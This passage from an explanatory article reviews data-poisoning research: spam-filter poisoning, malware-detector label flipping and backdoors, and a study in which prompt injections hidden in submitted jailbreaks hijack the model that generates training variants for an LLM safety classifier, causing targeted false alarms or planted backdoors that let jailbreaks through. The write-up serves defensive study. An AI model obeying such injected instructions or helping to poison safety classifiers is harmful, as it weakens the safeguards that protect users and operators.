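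The 1% poisoning rate understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. At a rate of 2%, or 204 messages, the newsgroup version contained about 6.4 times as many words and other fragments as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text in the training set. An operator who checked message length would almost certainly have noticed. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with less text would probably be harder to detect, and they did not study users who inspect their training mail. Their result is best read as showing how vulnerable the learning method is when nobody inspects that mail. Some other filters, such as SpamAssassin, combine a learned score with other checks, so the attack may affect them differently.

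### Blocking one expected message

Some attackers want to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They can guess some of its words, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and employees, and put them in their spam. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. It needs far less text than a dictionary attack because the attacker does not have to affect any other mail.

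The researchers tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a clean mailbox of 5,000 messages for each. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the label of 60% of the targets to "unsure" or "spam". With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it succeeded 32% of the time. The paper reports a 90% success rate for a well-informed attacker. These percentages are rough because they come from so few targets. The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original mailbox, but they are 6%, which is still well above the 1% poisoning rate in the dictionary experiment.

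The attacker can succeed after guessing so few words because including a word in the attack messages raises its spam score much more than omitting it lowers the score. Each attack message increases the number of spam messages containing the guessed words. It also increases the total number of spam messages, which slightly lowers the fraction of spam that contains each omitted word. Nelson and colleagues compared word scores before and after the attack in three of the target messages and found large increases for the included words and small decreases for the others.

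A successful focused attack barely changes the overall false positive rate, because blocking one of the 2,500 legitimate messages in a mailbox raises the rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

### Screening the training mail and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. One of them, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), checks each message before the filter trains on it. RONI draws 20 messages from the existing mail as a training set and another 50 as a validation set. It trains the filter once with the new message and once without it, then counts how many more mistakes the filter makes on the validation set when the message is included. It repeats this for five random draws and rejects the message if the average increase in mistakes is large.

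The training set has to be small for this to work. One message among 10,000 would hardly change the filter, but one among 21 makes up nearly 5% of the training data. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages delivered correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in the validation set. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

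Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also fairly narrow, and they did not test an attacker who tried to keep each message's damage below the cut-off.

RONI could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam, though the paper gives no exact catch rate. The target message has not arrived when the filter trains, so the validation set may contain nothing like it. If so, the attacker can make the filter block that message without causing errors that validation would detect.

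The other defence leaves the poisoned messages in the training set and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise those of spam too. If the messages stay in the same order when ranked by score, new thresholds can correct the errors, as with the uniform score shift in the previous section. The defence trains a filter on half of the mail and uses the other half to choose both thresholds. For each threshold it considers, it counts the spam that scores below it and the legitimate mail that scores above it. It sets the upper threshold where spam makes up 95% of these misplaced messages and the lower one where it makes up 5%. A variant with a narrower "unsure" band uses 90% and 10%.

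With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam at any poisoning rate tested, though it labelled a moderate share as "unsure". It also labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The rule sets the thresholds by the ratio between two kinds of misplaced message and does not limit how many there are. Once an attack has mixed the scores of spam and legitimate mail, most spam can therefore fall below the upper threshold without breaking the rule.

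Whether this counts as a success depends on how the email program handles "unsure" messages. If the program files them in a separate folder, the inbox stays mostly free of spam but also loses some legitimate mail. If the program leaves them in the inbox, the user sees nearly all the spam, and the filter's recall is close to zero. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the defence had failed to separate spam from legitimate mail adequately. They planned to try other thresholds, so the experiment does not settle whether a better rule could have recovered more of the filter's recall.

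### A safety classifier that learns from new jailbreaks

Safety classifiers that screen prompts to language models have a similar problem with retraining. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the model to answer a request it should refuse, often by disguising the request. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, and at first an operator has only a few examples of each.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and adapting to them quickly. When someone discovers a jailbreak that got past the classifier, another language model writes several variants of it. The operator fine-tunes the classifier on these variants so that it learns to recognise the whole kind of attack from a few examples. The paper measured how often new attempts succeeded as the defence saw more examples of six kinds of jailbreak. It also checked for false alarms on general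 traffic by measuring how often the updated system refused harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can use the generator to poison the classifier. They report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the rapid response framework in its safeguards. They ran their own experiments on a separate research set-up, with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models as the generator. Like the SpamBayes experiments, these experiments therefore don't show how often poisoning has affected deployed systems, including antivirus products that have had false alarms.

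The attacker in these experiments can only submit jailbreaks, and each one must be harmful enough for the operator to accept it as a genuine example. The attacker cannot change the harmless training data or any labels. But a submitted jailbreak can contain instructions aimed at the generator (prompt injection). If the injection works, the generator writes harmless prompts with a feature the attacker chose, such as a multiple-choice format. The operator's system treats everything the generator writes as a jailbreak variant, so it labels these prompts as harmful and trains the classifier on them.

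The SpamBayes attacker's messages were spam and were labeled correctly. In rapid response, the submitted jailbreak is also labeled correctly, but the harmless prompts the generator produces are mislabeled. Checking that each submission is a jailbreak therefore doesn't protect the training set.

Each training set had 6,000 samples: 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat and 3,000 generated variants labelled as jailbreaks. The generator made the variants from 900 original jailbreaks, called references, using each one three or four times. The references included 300 from each of three known attack methods. To reach a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker needed to poison 18 references, or 2% of the total. These would yield about 60 poisoned training samples if every injection worked, but some failed, so the actual rate was lower. Each poisoned reference produced at most four poisoned samples in this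 set-up, far fewer than the hundreds per input described in the paper's impact statement.

Huang, Chang and colleagues trained the classifier until it reached at least 90% accuracy on validation data for each of the three attack methods, and stopped before accuracy began to drop. The paper describes these data as jailbreaks and mentions no harmless prompts. If a validation set contains only positives, accuracy equals recall, and a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The stopping rule therefore ensured that the updated classifier caught jailbreaks, but it did not limit false alarms. RONI's validation set did include legitimate mail, but not the mail that a focused attacker targeted.

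### False alarms by format, subject and name

In one set of tests, Huang, Chang and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to make a classifier block all questions written in a particular format. They took exam questions from 15 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test for language models, and rewrote them in five formats. They poisoned a classifier against each format at a rate of 1%. They also tested the classifiers on GPQA, a set of questions the attacker had not used.

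| Format the attacker targeted | FPR on that format, MMLU | Highest FPR on any other format, MMLU | FPR on the targeted format, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 2.0% | 85.3% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 23.2% | 100% |
| JSON | 100% | 7.7% | 98.2% |
| HTML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |
| YAML | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |

JSON, HTML and YAML are common formats for structuring data or documents. Without poisoning, the false positive rate was about 0% on every format, for both the original classifier and one updated by ordinary rapid response. The similar results on GPQA suggest that the poisoned classifiers had learned to react to a question's format regardless of its topic. The attack on multiple-choice questions was less selective than the others, since it also made the classifier block almost a quarter of YAML questions.

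So few samples probably suffice for the same reason as with rare words in SpamBayes. Suppose only ten of the 3,000 harmless training prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the attacker adds 60 more labeled "harmful". The poisoned samples make up 1% of the training set but 86% of its multiple-choice questions. The classifier can fit nearly all its training data by treating the format as a sign of harm.

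Attacks on subjects worked less evenly. At the same poisoning rate, the FPR on the targeted subject was 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. The average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% on untargeted subjects. Unpoisoned classifiers had an FPR near zero throughout. The attack on econometrics also affected related subjects, such as machine learning, probably because the questions are similar.

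The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Rapid Poison* claimed that poisoning at 1% flips nearly all target labels. The later version describes the effect as substantial and in some cases near-complete, which is more accurate because the results range from 47% to 100%.

An attacker might also want the classifier to block any prompt that mentions a competitor's product. In one test, poisoning against the name "ChatGPT" made the classifier flag 98% of harmless prompts containing it, but only 19% of those containing "Claude". In another, it flagged 95% of the ChatGPT prompts and fewer than 12% of those about Claude or Gemini. Less refined versions of the attack were just as effective against ChatGPT but also blocked between 48% and 70% of the Claude prompts. A language model wrote the test prompts, and prompts about different AI assistants tend to be very similar, so Huang, Chang and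 colleagues expect the attack to block fewer prompts about other products in real traffic.

The spillover also depended on how many samples the classifier processed per training step. With fewer samples per step, an attack on the name "Gemini" led to an FPR of 98% on prompts about Gemini, 47% on prompts about Claude and 56% on prompts about ChatGPT, but the FPR on ordinary WildChat prompts stayed below 1%.

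If one harmless prompt in 200 mentions the targeted product, blocking 98% of those prompts adds about half a percentage point to the overall false positive rate, so an operator who checks an update only against general conversations would probably approve this classifier. The damage is much larger for the company that makes the product, or for a user who needs to ask about it.

The contrast was clearest for software questions. The attacker targeted prompts from SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real programming problems, and the poisoned classifier blocked all of them, but its false positive rate on general WildChat prompts was 0%.

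### False alarms on general queries

An attacker can also try to make the classifier block harmless prompts of every kind. Huang, Chang and colleagues tested this on two samples of WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat, which are both collections of real conversations, and on the harmless prompts from a safety test called XSTest. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the false positive rate on these four sets was between 39% and 50%, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after rapid response without poisoning.

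The paper's introduction reports a much higher FPR, up to 88% on general harmless prompts, with only 1% of the training data poisoned. The results section doesn't give a test set or set-up for this number. The chart in the workshop version by Huang, Chang and colleagues covers poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 12.5% and 16.7%, and its caption also gives 39–50% for 5%. The 88% might belong to one of the higher rates, or it might come from a different method of choosing the poisoned samples, which the paper says keeps the attack effective at 1%. The 39–50% range at a 5% poisoning rate is safer to cite because the paper states what it measured and at what rate.

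A rate of 5% requires much more access. The attacker needs about 90 poisoned references, which is 10% of all references in the experiment and 30% of those from the attack method they could manipulate. An operator doing ordinary monitoring would also notice the result quickly. The original rapid response benchmark measures refusals on WildChat, and running that check after the update would show the FPR rising to at least a dozen times its normal value.

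The broad attack is harder to explain by counting samples. At a rate of 5%, the attacker adds about 300 harmless-looking prompts labelled as harmful, while the operator has 3,000 similar prompts labelled as safe. If the classifier relied only on these proportions, it would give a typical prompt about a 9% probability of being harmful and let it through. It must have learned something more specific from the poisoned samples. For the same reason, Huang, Chang and colleagues doubt that adding more harmless training data would be enough by itself to defend against the attack.

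False alarms on this scale can help an attacker in two ways. The operator may have to withdraw the updated classifier, which delays protection against the latest jailbreaks, or may raise the threshold to eliminate the false alarms and lose recall, as happened with the software installers in the previous section. Huang, Chang and colleagues also used the generator to plant backdoors that made the classifier miss jailbreaks with a chosen feature.

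### Protecting the generator

Most of the damage depends on the prompt injection. When the attacker included a product name in the submitted jailbreaks but didn't try to give the generator instructions, a poisoning rate of 1% produced an FPR of 9.5% on prompts about ChatGPT, 6% on prompts about Claude and 8.5% on prompts about Gemini. These rates would still annoy users, but they are far below the 98% seen with prompt injection.

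Huang, Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the generator, Gemini, with Meta SecAlign, a language model that Meta had trained not to follow injected instructions, and repeated the attack on professional law. SecAlign did not follow the injection, and the false positive rate on law questions fell from 98% to 0%.

Huang, Chang and colleagues warn against relying on this result. They wrote a fixed set of injections by hand and did not adapt them to SecAlign. Other researchers have broken SecAlign and similar defences with attacks that adapt to the model, so a determined attacker might succeed where these injections failed. The test also covered only one subject. For this defence, the paper reports only the FPR, so it doesn't show whether SecAlign's variants teach the classifier to catch new jailbreaks as well as Gemini's do. The team suspects that a specialised paraphrasing model, which might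 be harder to hijack, would produce less useful variants.

Another option is to inspect each reference before it reaches the generator. In one test, a smaller Gemini model looked for injected instructions in 300 clean references and in 18 poisoned ones for each of seven versions of the attack. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean references and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones overall. It missed 24.1% in the version aimed at software questions and 18.5% in the version aimed at multiple-choice questions.

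The inspecting model is itself a security classifier, so the base-rate argument applies to it too. If 18 of 300 references are poisoned, it catches about 16 of them and wrongly flags about 11 clean ones, for a precision of roughly 60%. In a month without an attack, every reference it flags is a false alarm. Discarding those references leaves the operator with fewer examples of real jailbreaks, which might lower the updated classifier's recall.

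Cleaning the flagged references instead of discarding them did not work well either. When the inspecting model had correctly detected an injection, removing it left no text in 35% of cases, and traces of the injection remained in 56%. About two of the 18 poisoned references would get past the inspection, and the paper does not report how much damage those two could do.

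## How does poisoned training data lower recall in malware and intrusion detectors?

In the spam and jailbreak attacks above, the attacker got ordinary features into training examples labelled malicious. An attacker who wants malware to get through does the reverse, so the detector learns to associate the malware's features with a harmless label. The crudest method is to change training labels at random, which damages many decisions at once and usually noticeably lowers overall accuracy. More precise attacks hide one malware family or program and can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

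Many of these experiments date from 2009 to 2024 and used small models such as decision trees. Their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show how different kinds of poisoning work.

### Random flips and one-sided flips

A label-flipping attack changes the labels of training files but not the files themselves. Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) describe two versions in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*. A random attack flips labels in both classes to lower overall accuracy, while a one-sided attack flips labels in only one class so that the model gets that class wrong. To hide malware, the attacker would relabel malicious files as benign (harmless).

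The two versions affect different metrics because they change the probabilities the classifier learns in different ways. Suppose files with certain features have a probability q of being malicious, and the classifier has enough data to learn such probabilities accurately. If the attacker flips a share e of all labels at random, the classifier learns the probability e + (1 − 2e)q. If the attacker relabels a share e of the malicious files only, the classifier learns (1 − e)q. With e at 20%, the results are as follows.

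| True probability of malware | Learned after random flips | Learned after one-sided flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the random flips change no decisions, because every file stays on the same side of the threshold. The one-sided flips make the classifier miss files with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.625. Recall falls, the FPR falls or stays level, and precision usually rises, so an operator who looked only at false alarms might think the update had helped.

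Security classifiers often need a higher threshold to keep the false positive rate low. At a threshold of 0.9, both attacks would stop the classifier from flagging anything, since no learned probability can exceed 0.8. But the classifier would still rank the files in the right order, so a lower threshold could restore the old decisions.

Real classifiers are trained on limited data and partly memorise individual labels, so randomly flipped labels tend to cause scattered misses and false alarms. These errors lower recall and precision and raise the false positive rate. Flipping labels only from malicious to benign still mainly causes misses.

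### Malware detectors with 10% and 20% of labels flipped

In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) trained eight kinds of classifier on 216,352 Windows files, about 65% of them malware. They then retrained the classifiers with 10% of the training labels in each class flipped, and again with 20%.

The paper defines malware as the positive class, but its numbers are consistent only if it counted benign files as positive. The table converts the results for three classifiers so that recall is the share of malware caught. K-nearest neighbours gives each file the majority label of the most similar training files. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a support vector machine draws a single boundary between the two classes.

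| Classifier | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 0% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 3.8% |
| | 10% | 86.6% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 18.9% |
| | 20% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 17.8% |
| Random forest | 0% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 99.6% | 45.9% |
| | 10% | 80.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 39.8% |
| | 20% | 72.8% | 75.1% | 80.5% | 38.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 95.3% | 14.1% |
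| | 10% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| | 20% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 85.8% | 39.6% |

Recall falls at each poisoning step for all three classifiers, but the false positive rate (FPR) is erratic. The support vector machine's FPR jumps to 69%, then drops to 40% when the attacker flips more labels. In the same study, a small neural network's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3% with 10% of the labels wrong. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of this. The random forest was also a poor detector before any poisoning, wrongly flagging almost half of the benign test files despite 99.97% accuracy on its training data.

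The table probably overstates the damage as well. Aryal and colleagues write that they left the test data alone, but their numbers imply that the share of benign files in the test set rose from 35% to 38% and then to 41%. Flipping 10% and 20% of the test labels would produce almost exactly those shares. If this happened, some of the "errors" were correct decisions about files with wrong labels. Even a perfect detector would score only about 80% on a test set with a fifth of its labels flipped at random, so the 82% for k-nearest neighbours may reflect little real harm. A score above 80% would also mean that the flips weren't entirely random. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much a given number of flips lowers recall.

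### Why some models suffer more than others

*Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, a 2024 preprint by Paracha, Arshad and colleagues from Birmingham City University, tested six algorithms on four intrusion and botnet datasets of 1,367 to 692,703 records. The team flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels at random, in both directions.

Decision trees did worst overall. Flipping 15% of the labels in the UNSW-NB15 dataset lowered the tree's accuracy by 15.0% and raised its false positive rate by 14.9%. A decision tree splits its training data into ever smaller groups, and if a group contains only one record, the tree gives that record's label to every similar item in future. Flipping about 15% of the labels can therefore make about 15% of its correct decisions wrong. The flips also changed which features the tree relied on. In the smallest dataset,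 flipping 10% of the labels reduced the most important feature's share of total importance from 0.90 to 0.61.

The random forest lost only 8.5% of its accuracy in the UNSW-NB15 test. Its trees train on different samples of the data, so they don't all fit the same wrong labels, and averaging their predictions cancels some of the errors.

For k-nearest neighbours, the damage depends on k, the number of training records that vote on each item.

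| Dataset | k = 3, clean | k = 3, 25% flipped | k = 15, clean | k = 15, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 97.5% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| CTU-13 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 96.6% | 87.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 81.6% | 64.5% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.6% | 73.5% | 99.4% | 90.4% |

These figures are accuracies. Suppose an item's neighbours are all truly malicious and each has a 25% chance of carrying a flipped label. With three neighbours, the chance that a majority (at least two) have the wrong label is 15.6%. With fifteen, the chance that a majority (at least eight) do is only 1.7%. Measured losses are larger, partly because real neighbourhoods contain both classes, but they also fall as the number of neighbours rises.

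Using more neighbours lowered accuracy on clean data by at most 1.3 points, but the loss could be larger for rare malware. If a family has only seven training examples and all the other nearby files are benign, a majority vote of fifteen neighbours will always label that family's files benign. A setting that resists random label flips can therefore lower recall for small subgroups even without an attack.

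Support vector machines and naive Bayes fit a small number of parameters to all the data, so random label flips in both directions largely cancel out. If the decision boundary does move, many classifications can change. On CIC-IDS-2017, Paracha and colleagues report that poisoning rates of 20% to 25% produced a 35% fall in accuracy and a 74% rise in the FPR, while recall went up. They call this overfitting, but a model that had begun to flag most traffic would produce the same pattern. They report these same numbers for both algorithms, along with identical attack success rates on every dataset, so one set of results may be a copying error.

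Paracha and colleagues consider 10% to 15% the most effective poisoning rate because it does serious damage but is less obvious than 25%. But an attacker would need to control the labels of at least 10% of the training records, and any operator who tests an update would notice a 15% loss of accuracy. Random label flipping is more useful as a model of careless labelling than of a stealthy attack.

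### Altered files with correct labels

Attackers can often submit files to a public collection but not control their labels. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, tested how such files affect a detector. They used automatic tools to make malware look benign and benign programs look like malware, then put the altered files in the training data, apparently with their true labels. A benign program with malware-like features can lower recall because the detector learns to treat those features as harmless.

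When altered files from one tool at a time made up 10% of a small training set, recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% was between 59.6% and 63.8%, compared with 62.4% without poisoning. Some of the attacks therefore slightly improved the detector. Recall was measured at a fixed FPR, so a change in the threshold did not cause these results.

In a larger test with 30,000 training files and several tools combined, recall at the same FPR was 83.9% with altered benign files and 86.1% with altered malware. Altered benign files did more harm here, but only by about two percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 10%, altered files with correct labels did little damage when the attacker had no particular target.

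### Hiding one family or one program

An attacker can poison training data so that the detector misses a chosen type of malware. Kozák and Jureček describe an earlier attack by Sasaki and colleagues that raised the false negative rate (FNR) for the targeted type to over 80%, with little effect on other files. The attack needed a poisoning rate of 15% and worked against logistic regression, a simple linear model.

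In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues compared attacks on whole malware families with attacks on single programs. They used EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows files, with 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files. Half of each set was malware. They attacked a neural network and LightGBM, a detector that combines many small decision trees, and repeated the attacks for 234 malware families.

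The family attack adds benign examples with features altered to resemble those of the target family. After retraining, the detector tends to classify members of that family as benign too. The researchers changed the feature values directly, so some of the poisoned examples might not correspond to programs that could run.

The single-program attack is a backdoor. The attacker adds three sections to many benign files before they enter the training set, and later adds the same sections to one malicious program. The sections don't change what any of the programs do. The benign files keep their correct labels, so this attacker doesn't need to control labelling.

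| Attack | Detector | Poisoning rate | Target detected after attack | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | LightGBM | 1% | 47%, down from 95% | 95%, down from 98% |
| Single program | LightGBM | 4.1% | 50% | 97.85%, down from 97.87% |
| Single program | LightGBM | 8.7% | 0% | 97.12%, down from 97.87% |
| Single program | Neural network | 3.7% | 50% | 95.42%, down from 95.72% |
| Single program | Neural network | 7.5% | 0% | 94.91%, down from 95.72% |

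The paper doesn't report precision, recall or the FPR for the whole test set. When the target family was absent from the training data, the 1% attack lowered the family's detection rate further, to 39%. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the detectors still caught 14% to 27% of the target family. Overall accuracy dropped by seven to nine points, which the paper's summary rounds to 10%.

Most of the accuracy lost in the family attack comes from errors on files outside the targeted family. The families averaged about 1,000 files each, so missing half of one family would by itself lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, but accuracy fell by about three points at a poisoning rate of 1%.

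The single-program attack avoids most of this side damage because ordinary files don't carry the trigger, but it needs much more poison. A poisoning rate of 7.5% is about 45,000 files in this training set, and Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to upload a few million files to public sources to be certain of success. They suggest hiding the trigger in a popular code library, so that other people's software would spread it. The attacker then couldn't choose which benign files carried the trigger. The attack worked with randomly chosen files too, but less well. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the detector missed real copies of the WannaCry ransomware that carried the trigger.

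Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. The neural network's accuracy fell by 0.81 percentage points, or about 1,600 additional errors on the 200,000 test files. If these were all false alarms, the FPR would have risen by 1.6 percentage points, enough to make an antivirus product unusable. An equal drop in recall, if the errors were all misses, would be much easier to overlook.

Shapira and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks by testing 20 files from each family before and after retraining. They raised an alarm if detection of any family fell by more than 20 percentage points. This caught about 99% of the family attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, but almost none of the single-program attacks, because the rest of the targeted program's family remained detectable. Lowering the limit to five points caught 73% of the single-program attacks on LightGBM but raised false alarms in 70%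 of clean cases. In a sample of 20, one file changes the detection rate by five points, so random changes after retraining can easily look like an attack. The family check also assumes the operator already has labelled examples of the targeted family.

### Mislabelled adversarial malware

Wrong labels make targeted poisoning far easier. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) studied what happens when someone alters malware to look benign and the system that labels new training files labels it benign. The detector's next update then trains on that malware as a benign example. This could happen to operators who take their labels from antivirus products.

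Researchers used five automatic tools to alter malware from two collections, one sorted by family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware. For each collection, they trained 99 LightGBM classifiers, one for each combination of nine poisoning rates (0.1% to 20%) and eleven shares of mislabelled files (none to all). They tested each classifier on ordinary files and on altered malware that it had not seen in training. The evasion rate is the share of this altered malware that the classifier missed, or its false negative rate (FNR) on that subgroup.

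| Family collection | No poisoning | 0.5% poisoning, all mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary files | 0.9960 | 0.9960 |
| Precision on ordinary files | 0.9999 | At least 0.992 |
| Recall on ordinary files | 0.9922 | At least 0.992 |
| Recall on altered malware | 73.9% | 7.2% |

The paper reports only F1 for the poisoned classifier on ordinary files, but an F1 of 0.9960 means that precision and recall were both at least 0.992. The ordinary test set contained none of the altered malware, so F1 could stay about the same even though the classifier missed 92.8% of the altered malware. Across all 99 classifiers for this collection, F1 never fell below 0.989, even with 20% of the training data poisoned.

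Adding altered malware to the training data generally made the classifier better at catching such files when at most a tenth of them were mislabelled, but evasion rose at every poisoning rate tested when a fifth or more were. In the type collection, however, where the classifier missed 72.9% of altered malware even without poisoning, training on the altered files still helped when a fifth of them had wrong labels.

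The earlier formula for one-sided flips may explain how the classifier could go wrong when 80% of the labels were right. If the classifier learns to recognise files altered by these tools and a fifth of them are labelled benign, it gives them a malware probability of at most 0.8. Košťál and Jureček used a threshold of 0.871 when they built the collection. They don't specify the threshold for the retrained classifiers, but if it was the same, mislabelling 13% of the altered malware would push its malware probability below the threshold.

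A poisoning rate of 0.5% is much more realistic than the rates in the label-flipping studies, but the other conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the 92.8% was measured as if the labelling system had already failed. The altered test files were made with the same tools as the poisoned training files. The researchers also did not check whether the altered programs still worked.

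The high F1 is partly misleading. The family collection has only 17 families with many similar files, and a classifier trained on it caught 27.5% of the malware in the type collection. The researchers also split files into training and test sets without regard to date, which tends to inflate results.

Most of the altered malware was designed to fool older detectors. The standard 2018 EMBER classifier detected only 42.1% of the original family collection, while the 2024 version detected 97.6%. The tools used to alter the malware had little success against the 2024 version or most leading antivirus products. A more robust labelling system would therefore let fewer wrong labels into the training data, but the experiment shows that even a few can do a lot of damage.

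### Slow poisoning of anomaly detectors

Some intrusion detectors have no malicious training examples. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it, so an attacker can poison it by getting unusual traffic accepted as normal, without changing any labels.

Suppose a detector flags a network link if its traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's average, and it retrains each week on the traffic it has accepted. An attacker plans a flood that will double the normal volume. The detector would flag this, so the attacker first adds harmless junk traffic, raising the total by 10% a week without triggering an alarm. After six weeks, the average is 1.77 times its original level, and the limit is 2.13 times the original average. The attacker can now stop sending junk and launch the flood without being flagged.

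The false alarm count doesn't reveal this problem, since the rising limit makes false alarms less likely. Comparing each updated detector with the previous week's doesn't help much either, because each change is small. The operator would see the problem by replaying an old recording of the flood after every update.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a more sophisticated poisoning attack, on a detector that monitored a backbone network, which carries traffic between smaller networks. The detector used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how traffic on many links varied together, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker added junk traffic along the route of a planned flood, so that the detector learned to treat large variations on that route as normal.

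In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased the junk traffic gradually over several weeks of retraining. This took longer than poisoning a single training period but required less junk traffic at a time. Even moderate amounts made the detector considerably more likely to miss the later flood. A version of the detector based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme data points, was much less affected. The network data and the detection method are now old, and the results don't apply directly to current products.

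Gradual poisoning is hard to distinguish from the legitimate changes that make retraining necessary. New applications alter normal traffic, and a detector that never adapts raises more and more false alarms. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, point out that tools for finding new kinds of traffic may also select poisoned items for retraining. Tools that look for a rising error rate can miss poisoned items that the current model still classifies correctly, and tools that compare old and new traffic as a whole can miss a few poisoned items among many genuinely new ones. Their experiments concern backdoors in network and Android malware detectors, so they don't measure how quickly gradual poisoning would lower recall.

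## Why can accuracy and F1 hold steady while one kind of decision fails?

Several of the attacks described so far ruined a classifier's decisions about one kind of item but barely changed its overall scores. This happened mostly because accuracy, F1 and the area under the ROC curve combine results from many items, so a small group has little influence on them.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

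Divide a test set into subgroups that don't overlap, such as individual malware families and kinds of legitimate software. Let w be a subgroup's share of the test set and a the share of its items that the classifier gets right. Then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

If an update changes the results for only one subgroup, overall accuracy changes by the subgroup's share of the test set times the change in the subgroup's accuracy. So if a subgroup that makes up 1% of the test set fails completely, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

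*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe two ways a loss can disappear from the total. Dilution makes a large loss in a small group a small loss overall, and compensation occurs when gains in some groups cancel losses in others. An update that greatly worsens performance on one group while improving it on another can therefore leave accuracy exactly the same as an update that changes nothing.

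The million-item classifier from the first section shows how strong dilution can be. Only 1,000 of its items are malicious, and it catches 95% of them. Suppose an update makes it miss every member of a malware family that accounts for 50 of those 1,000 items. It used to catch 47.5 of the 50 on average, so recall falls by 4.75 percentage points. Accuracy falls by only about 0.005 points, because it is measured over all million items.

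Suppose instead that the update blocks every item in a benign subgroup that makes up 0.5% of legitimate traffic. This adds 4,990 false alarms. The table shows both failures, first at the real prevalence of 0.1% and then on a test set that is half malicious.

| Measure | Before the update | Malware family missed | Benign subgroup blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90.25% | 95% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
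| Accuracy, real prevalence | 99.895% | 99.890% | 99.396% |
| Precision, real prevalence | 48.7% | 47.5% | 13.7% |
| F1, real prevalence | 0.644 | 0.622 | 0.239 |
| Accuracy, balanced set | 97.5% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| Precision, balanced set | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| F1, balanced set | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.971 |

Each test set obscures a different failure. Malware is so rare in real traffic that missing the one family barely lowers accuracy. The balanced set makes that loss easier to see, but it contains far too few legitimate items for each malicious one, so a large increase in false alarms lowers precision by only half a point. An operator who tested only on the balanced set might release an update that makes six out of seven alarms false in real traffic.

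*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) states a general upper limit on accuracy loss and illustrates it with a model that recognises vehicles by sound. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. When 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) were relabelled as cars, the model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its accuracy was 87.6% both with and without the attack.

The weighted average casts some doubt on this result. If the original model had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the original model already got many trucks wrong or the attacked model improved on other vehicles. Dahme doesn't report accuracy for each class, so we can't tell which. A model that labelled every vehicle a car would also have scored about 84%, so accuracy was a poor measure even without the attack. The 48 recordings were about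 a quarter of the trucks in the training data, and Dahme acknowledges that having so few trucks partly explains the attack's success. The limit is sound as long as w is the subgroup's share of the test set and the attack does no damage outside the subgroup.

### How many items it takes to notice

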